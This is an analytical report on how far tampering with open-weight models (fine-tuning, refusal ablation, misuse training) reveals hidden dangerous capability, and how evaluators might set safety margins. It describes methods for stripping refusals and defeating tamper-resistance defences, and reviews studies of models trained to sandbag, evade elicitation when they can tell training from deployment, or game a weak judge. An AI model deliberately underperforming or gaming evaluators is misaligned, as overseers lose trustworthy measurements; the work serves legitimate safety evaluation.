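The main measure is StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines willingness to answer harmful requests with how specific and convincing the answers are. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, and their highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests framed like jailbreak prompts, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so the choice among the three made little difference.

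Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are not better protected against fine-tuning. After the same LoRA attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Both larger models are still small compared with current frontier systems.

Defences against tampering mostly failed. The February 2026 version of *TamperBench* listed Triplet as a leading defence, but the June revision dropped that conclusion. In the revision, a defence of this type left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average of 0.85 after malicious tampering, the same as with no defence. TAR lowered that model's average from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on two others. An already published TAR model did somewhat better, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. This agrees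 with what Che and colleagues found.

TamperBench suggests that the earlier results, at least those on refusals, are not peculiar to one Llama model. It doesn't test models that have undergone unlearning or compare tampering with prompt attacks, so it can't be used to confirm the figure of 64 out of 65 or to calculate a tampering gap. Its score also combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answers. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter one because its harmful answers were worse, even though the two refused about equally often.

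### Stronger defences and longer attacks

Defences have improved since Che and colleagues ran their tests, though by less than their developers often report. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but when other researchers attack those models, the best withstand only several hundred steps. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested a new unlearning method alongside RMU and ELM, and none withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. The new method held up best when the fine-tuning used Wikipedia text, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on documents related to the unlearned subject.

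Developers can also filter hazardous documents out of the original training data so that the model never learns the material. *DETER* (2026) goes further and suppresses learning about a subject during that training. By its measure, this more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning compared with either filtering alone or RMU.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether slow recovery shows that knowledge is missing. A language model decides which earlier words to draw on by multiplying two sets of internal numbers, called queries (q) and keys (k). Multiplying one set by a constant α and dividing the other by α leaves the product, and so every answer, unchanged:

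(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

However, fine-tuning adjusts the weights behind each set separately, so the rescaling can make a model learn faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues applied the rescaling to two models from the Deep Ignorance project, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and fine-tuned both on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy on the fine-tuning questions from 58.5% to 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering.

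That conclusion seems too strong, because accuracy on the fine-tuning questions can come from memorizing them. On questions held back from fine-tuning, the filtered model rose from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. Each figure comes from only three runs with a spread of 2 to 5 points, so the remaining difference is uncertain. But rescaling alone added nine points, even though it doesn't change the model's answers before fine-tuning. An evaluator who measured the tampering gap with 293 steps and no rescaling would therefore have underestimated what an attacker could get from the same model in the same number of steps.

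## How far removing refusals and training for misuse raise open-weight scores

Fine-tuning raised the scores of the unlearned Llama models because earlier training had suppressed their knowledge. Developers of open-weight models more often leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training, and can also train the model to do harmful tasks better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both among the risks of releasing weights.

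These kinds of tampering produce different gaps. A refusal gap is ability a test misses because the model declines to answer. A suppression gap is ability a test misses because training has hidden the model's knowledge, as in the unlearning experiments. Added ability is something the model could not do under any prompt until tampering taught it something new or gave it a new tool.

### Accuracy and compliance in the Safety Gap Toolkit

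Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens when someone removes refusals from open-weight models. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their main measure is

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. The toolkit records whichever of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers used a language model to help write a separate set of these requests, 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. The safety gap is effective dangerous capability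 after someone removes the safeguards, minus its value before.

The table shows the biology results for one removal method, a short fine-tuning run on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Accuracy and compliance are percentages, and the gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after | Gap |
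|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57 → 57 | 2 → 58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 66 → 67 | 3 → 70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 73 → 73 | 0 → 73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82 → 82 | 18 → 78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 85 → 85 | 3 → 80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51 → 45 | 74 → 51 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67 → 67 | 75 → 79 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
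| Qwen 7B | 75 → 75 | 43 → 98 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81 → 82 | 20 → 95 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 92 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Except in the smallest Qwen model, which fine-tuning seems to have damaged, accuracy changed by no more than a point. Almost all of the gap comes from compliance. For the largest Llama, the calculation is

before: 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03
after: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

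The gap is 0.65, although the model answered 85% of the WMDP questions correctly both before and after the tampering. An evaluator who used only WMDP would have seen no effect from the tampering, but would have measured the model's knowledge correctly from the start.

Dombrowski and colleagues also tried refusal ablation, which needs no training and edits the weights to cancel a pattern of activations associated with refusing. It worked better on most models. Every model of 7 billion parameters or more that they ablated complied with 98 to 100% of the biology requests, and the gap for Llama 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Ablation also did less damage. Llama 8B's score for answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70% after fine-tuning on harmful requests, but only to 92% after ablation. They could not produce a good ablated version of the 405B model, so its true refusal gap may be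 larger than the table shows.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Fine-tuning Llama 8B on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance from 0% to 86%. A company that customizes an open-weight model for ordinary work could therefore publish a version that refuses much less often without intending to.

### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly true in both families, but the increase is uneven. Llama 70B has a smaller gap than Llama 8B under both fine-tuning and ablation, because it complied with 18% of the biology requests before anyone tampered with it.

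The gap between scores before and after tampering can also widen because a developer has improved the refusals. Between Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 72B, the gap grew by 0.57. The score after tampering rose by 0.24 because the larger model knew more, and the score before tampering fell by 0.33 because the larger model refused more. More than half of the growth came from better refusal training. The score after tampering is the better measure of how dangerous a model is without safeguards, and it rose more slowly than the gap. This is one reason not to extend the trend to larger closed models.

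The measure is crude in other ways. A model that knew no biology and agreed to everything would still score 0.25 by guessing. The correction for guessing used earlier lowers the fine-tuned Llama 1B's score from 0.33 to about 0.25, and the fine-tuned Llama 405B's from 0.68 to 0.64. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions. The WMDP questions used to measure accuracy are mostly harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of accuracy and compliance will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions. Nobody has published a test with realistic harmful requests and expert answers, partly because the answers would be hazardous.

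### What to do with a helpful-only model

An evaluator who already has a helpful-only model should add nothing for refusals. The model already complies with nearly 100% of requests, so adding the gap from the toolkit would correct for refusals twice. The evaluator can check this by counting the remaining refusals. If the model still declines 4% of the questions, answering them could raise its score by at most 4 points.

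A helpful-only model can still have a suppression gap, because removing refusals does not restore unlearned knowledge. To account for this gap, the evaluator would need to fine-tune the model or add a margin for what fine-tuning might recover.

An evaluator who has only the public version of a model can estimate the refusal gap from its transcripts. Suppose the model refuses 60 of 100 open-ended questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 20 wrong. Its score is 20%, and without refusals it would be between 20% and 80%. If the model were as accurate on the refused questions as on the others, it would score 50%. That may be too high, since models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest. But this estimate seems better than using a gap measured on another model, because it comes from the model under test.

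Refusal gaps differ a good deal between models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes refusal ablation on 24 open-weight models, including Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, and sorts them into three tiers by how susceptible they were. The most reliable predictors of this were the type of safety training and the model's architecture. Defences against fine-tuning don't necessarily close the gap. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models hardened against fine-tuning kept the knowledge from their original training and remained vulnerable to attacks that involve no training, including refusal ablation.

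Some newer models have few refusals to remove, at least in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack simulated networks. The evaluators tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so refusals should not have distorted the comparison much. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area, scored 24%. The allowance for refusals on those tests would be close to zero. However, the assessment did not include fine-tuning, so it did not measure what someone could get from the weights with further training.

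### OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for misuse

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

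They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards as a model attempts tasks. They trained one version of the model only to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general ability. A second version also practised biology problems with a web browser, and a third practised hacking exercises in a coding environment.

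The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so the researchers could not use them as a fair test. They used other tests, four of which appear below. The expert scores come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss before training | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | 0%, because it refused | Above 20% |
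| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below 42% | Below 42% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below 36.4% | Below 36.4% |

The model exceeded an expert score only on the test it had refused to take. It still fell short of an expert score at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had built extra training data for that skill. On the multiple-choice test, the researchers used more computation by having many copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer, but the score stayed about the same.

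The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High". The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three. On four other tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing.

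gpt-oss had at most a small advantage over other open-weight models. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice test and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on published procedures. It was clearly better than its open-weight competitors on unpublished procedures, but it already was before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those competitors and acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison supports their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open models. It is less useful for estimating how far ordinary tests understate a model's ability, because the other models received weaker elicitation.

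### Small gains in hacking

For the cyber version, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on harder, professional-level challenges. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of statistical error, and ended 3 points below o3's. On five simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, no model solved any scenario without help, before or after training.

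Wallace and colleagues offer several explanations. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no lost points to regain by removing refusals. A web browser helped little. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and persisting with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such skills. Other methods, including training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points.

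Repeated attempts offered a larger gain. The researchers allowed 12 tries per challenge and estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

The small gain is consistent with the result for the unmodified Llama, which gained only about a point on WMDP from tampering. In both cases nobody had suppressed the relevant knowledge, and refusals did not affect the score. But OpenAI's result may depend on how much training gpt-oss had already had. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes open models trained specifically for cybersecurity. In one experiment on writing exploits, the model's coverage of the abilities tested rose by almost half, from 12.96% to 19.05%. Performance on capture-the-flag challenges also depended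 heavily on the training recipe. The models still trailed the best closed ones on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce flaws in real software. GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 85.6% on it and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

### Revealed ability and added ability

Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do, but the gpt-oss training could also have added ability, since it included new biology problems, expert data and practice using a browser. Using the resulting gain as a margin for missed ability requires knowing how much of that ability the model had before the training.

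The study separates the effect of refusals fairly well. In its review of the method, METR (2025) asked OpenAI to report which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability, and OpenAI published results for the version trained only against refusals. The original model refused often on only one of the four biology tests, the long written questions, so any gain on the other three must have come mostly from something other than fewer refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool.

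A browser can give a model information it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites an experiment in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well once it had a document containing the answers. A gain from browsing is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge. It still belongs in an evaluation, because any chatbot user can look up documents and paste them in. An evaluator with black-box access can measure that gain directly, without estimating it from tampering experiments.

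The remaining effect is from the biology training itself, and the study can't show whether that training revealed existing ability or added new ability. The data could have taught the model new facts, helped it use facts it already had, or made it better at using the browser. To separate these, the researchers would have needed to test versions trained with and without the biology data, each with and without a browser, and to check whether the model knew the relevant facts before the training.

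Wallace and colleagues infer from one comparison that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources, which could have left large gaps in its knowledge for further training to fill. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology sources in this way. This evidence is limited, and Wallace and colleagues also list the filtered documents among the things that could have raised the score further.

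Training can add ability in other settings. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open-weight models can gain some of a stronger closed model's scientific ability when fine-tuned on that model's harmless answers. Such a gain depends on the closed model as well as the one under test.

Ability gained through training for misuse belongs in a safety margin only if attackers could train the model themselves. The size of the gain also depends on their data and budget, so anyone who includes it in a margin needs to specify which attacker they are assuming.

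Despite its title, the study does not establish a worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple software to run the model. The absolute results are also out of date. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI, though the network was different and deliberately vulnerable.

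Readers also can't tell how close gpt-oss came to being classified as "High" after worst-case training. OpenAI judged the model to be below that level and told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

| What the researchers changed | What the gap measures | Which black-box test it could correct |
|---|---|---|
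| Removed refusals | Refusal gap: ability the model has but declines to use | Open-ended tests of a public version that refuses; not tests of a helpful-only model, and hardly ever WMDP |
| Fine-tuned a model after unlearning | Suppression gap: knowledge that earlier training had hidden | Knowledge tests of a model whose developer may have suppressed the subject, including a helpful-only version |
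| Trained the model on dangerous subjects, with tools | Added ability, mixed with any ability the training revealed | Tests of a model that attackers could train themselves, if the evaluator tried neither the training nor the tools |

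## Whether fine-tuning reveals everything a model can do

Tampering can miss some of a model's ability, just as prompting can. If a model scores 30% when prompted and 60% after fine-tuning, its true ceiling might be 60% or 80%. If it is 80%, a margin based on the 30-point gap would be too small. Nobody can check this on an ordinary model, because its ceiling is unknown. Researchers have therefore trained models to hide an ability, so that they know the ceiling in advance.

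Let s be such a model's score before tampering, t its score afterwards, and c its score when the researchers unlock the ability. The recovery rate is

r = (t − s) / (c − s).

If a model scores 10 before tampering (s) and 50 after it (t), and its full capability would score 60 (c), tampering recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points and missed 10. The recovered share, r, is 0.8. An evaluator who knows the usual value of r can estimate the points missed on another model as (t − s) × (1/r − 1). With the scores above, this formula gives 40 × 0.25 = 10.

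### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to get the models to do well without the password on programming problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and explanations of errors in code.

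Fine-tuning on a few correct sample answers was usually enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single sample often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on problems from one subject usually unlocked the other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

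Greenblatt and colleagues recovered only part of the hidden ability when the sample answers were poor or unsuitable. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised scores above that model's own but often left them far below the ceiling, however many answers they used. On explanations of code errors, scores fell far short of the ceiling even with good reference answers. The hidden ability on that task came from reinforcement learning, which had produced better explanations than imitating the reference answers could. When they used answers from the strong model itself, they recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on every task.

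Reinforcement learning without sample answers recovered most of the ability in programming and code explanation but did much worse in mathematics. Because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, it seldom produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

AISI repeated the exercise with larger models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built five models, and another tried to work out which were hiding ability. Two of the five were, both based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test brought both up to at least their unlocked scores.

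Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by more than the model was hiding. One of the two models was hiding 13 points on a set of hacking challenges, and fine-tuning raised its score by about 35. Fine-tuning also raised the score of a model that was hiding nothing by 10 points on difficult science questions. The evaluators kept the highest-scoring stage of training, which would add to the excess. The extra points matter when deciding whether to release a model's weights, because an attacker could gain them the same way, but they inflate estimates of how much a closed model's public version is hiding.

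Other kinds of training were much less reliable. The model that hid only its hacking ability kept hiding it after fine-tuning on other tasks. Training against refusals brought refusals close to zero on both models, but their test scores mostly fell. A helpful-only model could therefore complete an entire evaluation with its ability still hidden.

### When prompting does better than fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used password-locked models and a tougher variant, circuit-broken models, in which training changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), Hofstätter's team compared sample answers in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

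A later test on the same kinds of model was less reassuring. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with two simple prompting methods. One gave the model five solved examples, and the other wrote the first words of its reply. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four versions of a Mistral model.

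| Model | Better prompting method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 58 | 39 | 28 |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51 | 21 | 18 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61 | 55 | 58 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28 | 34 | 29 |

Prompting outperformed fine-tuning on three of the four models, the opposite of what Che and colleagues found on 64 of their 65. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Five full fine-tuning runs on the first model averaged 28% with a spread of 17 points, so an evaluator who did only one run could have reported almost any figure from 10% to 45%.

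The ability was still in the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads, small components that move information between words, whose activity became less coordinated when the model underperformed. Training an adjustment to those heads alone brought both password-locked models to about 52%. A low score after ordinary fine-tuning can therefore result from a bad training run rather than a missing ability. Evaluators should repeat the runs and take the highest score from any method, including prompting.

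Fine-tuning can also damage the ability it is supposed to bring out. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary model found 71% of a set of hard-to-spot software flaws, but only 24 to 32% after short fine-tuning runs on a weaker model's answers. A version trained to conceal such flaws found at most 8% after the same runs. An evaluator who saw only that last figure would have underestimated the ability by more than 60 percentage points.

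### Weak teachers and failed exploration

The researchers in these experiments usually had correct answers to train the model on. Ryd and colleagues' *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) examines what happens when the evaluators are weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the design. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time, knowing how the other team would try to undo the training. The other team had ten verified answers and two weaker models as teachers, GPT-4o-mini and the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming contests.

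| Training used to recover the ability | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost always failed |
| Fine-tuning on a weak teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. When a weak model judged the answers, gpt-oss learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose without any gain in accuracy. When the reward came from the ten verified answers instead, gpt-oss almost never produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning worked after a round of fine-tuning, which stopped the model from consistently answering wrongly and so produced some correct answers to reinforce.

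The combined method depended on the model not being able to tell training from real use. When the researchers gave it clues that helped it tell them apart, recovery with the Llama teacher fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly in training but continued to underperform elsewhere.

Jang and colleagues found the same contrast between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Their locked version of Qwen3-14B passed about 65% of programming tests normally, but about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score of the most strongly locked version. Fine-tuning on good answers from a smaller Qwen model closed the gap in about 100 steps. On biology questions with a search tool, ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98%, whereas reinforcement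 learning had lowered it.

These results affect how to read OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for misuse, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning. If the model had been hiding ability in biology, that training might not have revealed it. There is no sign that it was, and its ordinary scores were already close to those of comparable models. But a small gain from reinforcement learning alone is weak evidence that a model has no further capability.

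### Knowledge a model never learned

A small gap is accurate if the model lacks the knowledge. The clearest cases are the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which researchers at EleutherAI and AISI trained from scratch. Before training some of them, the researchers removed documents that might contain hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training documents, with no noticeable loss of unrelated ability.

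The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which contains little of the relevant biology, quickly undid the suppression in models that had once learned the material but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

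Evaluators could therefore test for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning a model on unrelated text, such as Wikipedia. This training can release knowledge but can hardly teach it, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the knowledge. If only text on the hazardous subject raises the score, the model is probably learning. The starting score can't distinguish these cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical in a model's behaviour. The test is less informative when training on Wikipedia produces no gain, since some well-hidden abilities also stay hidden after unrelated training.

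A model that lacks knowledge can still do harm if a user pastes in documents that contain the answers. No defence tested in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with such documents. The paper also treats the results of its own attacks as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. That caution was justified, because Rosati and colleagues later got nine more points out of one of its filtered models by rescaling the weights before fine-tuning.

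### What has to be true for fine-tuning to bound ability

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions behind treating a fine-tuned score as an upper limit on a model's capability. If a model underperforms on the test, it must also underperform on the training examples, or training has nothing to correct. Underperforming must raise the model's error or lower its reward during training. And the training process must be good enough to remove the behaviour.

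The assumption about coverage fails when there is too little data. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model underperforms on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, that task may not be among the five used for training. In a real example, the AISI model still performed below its ability on hacking after training on other subjects.

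The assumption that training penalizes a model for underperforming fails when the demonstrations are poor. If the best human answer is worse than what the model could produce, the model can get the top training score by copying the human answer, and its extra ability stays hidden. This can happen well before models surpass people in general, because models often work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to imitate the experts could make them worse. Poor demonstrations also seem to have caused the shortfall on code explanations in Greenblatt and colleagues' study.

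Reinforcement learning fails when the model doesn't explore well enough, even if the scoring is perfect, as happened with the ten verified answers. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies for the model to try, then check that it carries them out competently. This works only if somebody can think of the right strategy.

Evaluators may have no training method that can elicit some of a model's abilities. For instance, a model might learn from experience over a month-long task, even though its developer has no practical way to train on tasks that long. Redwood accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin covers the capabilities it misses, but does not propose how large that margin should be.

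### Whether attackers face the same limits

One reply is that fine-tuning's shortfall hardly matters, because an attacker also needs good examples, enough data and training runs that work. If a well-equipped evaluator can't bring out an ability, a criminal with a rented computer probably can't either. Redwood makes a version of this argument for misuse by comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors is likely to be larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands in for.

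A lack of data may well limit attackers more than a lack of computing power. The long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many people could afford. But making the WMDP questions and training texts cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

The reply is convincing for attackers who are weaker than the evaluator and use today's methods. But a government weapons programme could have expert answers that an evaluator is not allowed to see, and after an open release, attackers can wait for better methods. Someone who finds a prompt that unlocks the ability, as a password does, needs no training data. The reply also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, since a model that is deliberately underperforming can simply stop doing so.

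### How much to add

A specific allowance is best justified when the evaluator fine-tunes on correct answers to the same kind of task. With ten such answers, Ryd and colleagues recovered at least 83% of full performance. Since 1/0.83 − 1 is about 0.2, an evaluator with similar answers could add a fifth of the gain from tampering to the tampered score. The 83% is a share of the model's full performance, not just of the hidden part, but this makes little difference because the locked model got most answers wrong. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning would justify a slightly smaller addition, about a seventh of the gain.

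Che and colleagues' results allow a rough check, since the unmodified Llama's 70% on WMDP serves as the ceiling for its unlearned versions. The version unlearned with representation rerouting scored 26%, and tampering raised that to 66%. A margin of one fifth of that 40-point gain is 8 points, which more than covers the remaining 4-point gap to the ceiling. The same rule covers the gap for six of the eight unlearning methods. The margin is about 7 points too small for RMU and far too small for TAR, whose model could barely write.

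A proportional allowance also works when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the gain from tampering is then small and so is a fifth of it. But it adds nothing when tampering has produced no gain. The evidence does not support a figure for reinforcement learning used alone, for training on a different task from the one tested, or for a model built to resist tampering. When demonstrations are poor or the model can tell training from use, recovery rates of 36 to 60% would mean adding between two-thirds and nearly twice the measured gain. Those rates come from a single study of one artificially trained model answering short questions, and are too uncertain to use as a rule. No experiment of this kind covers abilities beyond what any human can demonstrate.

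An evaluator who has the weights can replace the borrowed 83% with a measurement, using a method Greenblatt and colleagues introduced. The evaluator hides a known ability in a copy of the model, applies the planned tampering, and measures how much of the ability comes back. This tests the evaluator's own data, settings and skill, and it would have exposed the erratic fine-tuning runs on the Mistral models. It can't test for an ability that nobody knows how to unlock, because the recovered performance has to be compared with a known maximum.

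## Turning measured gaps into a margin

An evaluator who cannot tamper with a model would have to estimate its tampering gap from other models. Suppose a new model scores 45% on the biology part of WMDP under the best black-box method tried, and its developer has set the capability threshold at 70%. Che and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct are enough to work out a margin for the new model. The calculation below is an illustration, not an established procedure.

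The evaluator finds comparable measurements, computes a gap for each open-weight model, and decides which of those models the new one resembles. The margin is either the mean of the similar models' gaps or a value near the top of their range. The evaluator adds the margin to the new model's score and checks how well the same rule would have worked on models left out of the calculation.

### Comparable measurements

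Evaluators have to give the open-weight models the same test as the new model and put the same effort into black-box prompting, because weak prompting lowers the black-box score and so enlarges the gap. For the eight unlearned versions of Llama, the mean gap is 29 points when measured from the best of the five prompt attacks and 34 points from plain questioning. For ELM alone, the gaps are 33 and 47 points. An evaluator who asked the new model only plain questions should use the gaps measured from plain questioning.

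Elicitation effort is hard to match exactly across models because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, there is always another way to raise a model's score. A practical solution is to run one fixed set of prompts, tools and token budgets on every model, including the new one. *TamperBench* can't supply the gaps because it doesn't compare tampering with prompt attacks.

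### The reference group

The table shows, in percentage points, each version's tampering gap and the margin an evaluator would have chosen for that version by averaging the other seven versions' gaps.

| Unlearning method | Tampering gap | Mean of the other seven gaps | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| RMU | 23 | 30 | +7 |
| RMU+LAT | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| RepNoise | 35 | 28 | −7 |
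| ELM | 33 | 29 | −4 |
| RR | 38 | 28 | −10 |
| TAR | 7 | 32 | +25 |
| PB&J | 32 | 29 | −3 |

The eight gaps have a mean of 29 points and a median of 32.5. Adding the mean to the new model's 45% gives 74%, which is above the 70% threshold, so precautions apply. Using the unmodified Llama's gap of −4 instead would give 41%. The margin should not fall below zero, since the model has already shown 45%, but even 45% is well under the threshold. Whether precautions apply therefore depends on the choice of reference group.

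Mixing the groups does not solve the problem, because an evaluator could then reverse the decision by adding two ordinary models to the group, without learning anything about the new model. Including the unmodified Llama lowers the mean gap to 25 points and the adjusted score to just over 70%. Adding a second model like it would lower the score to 67.5%.

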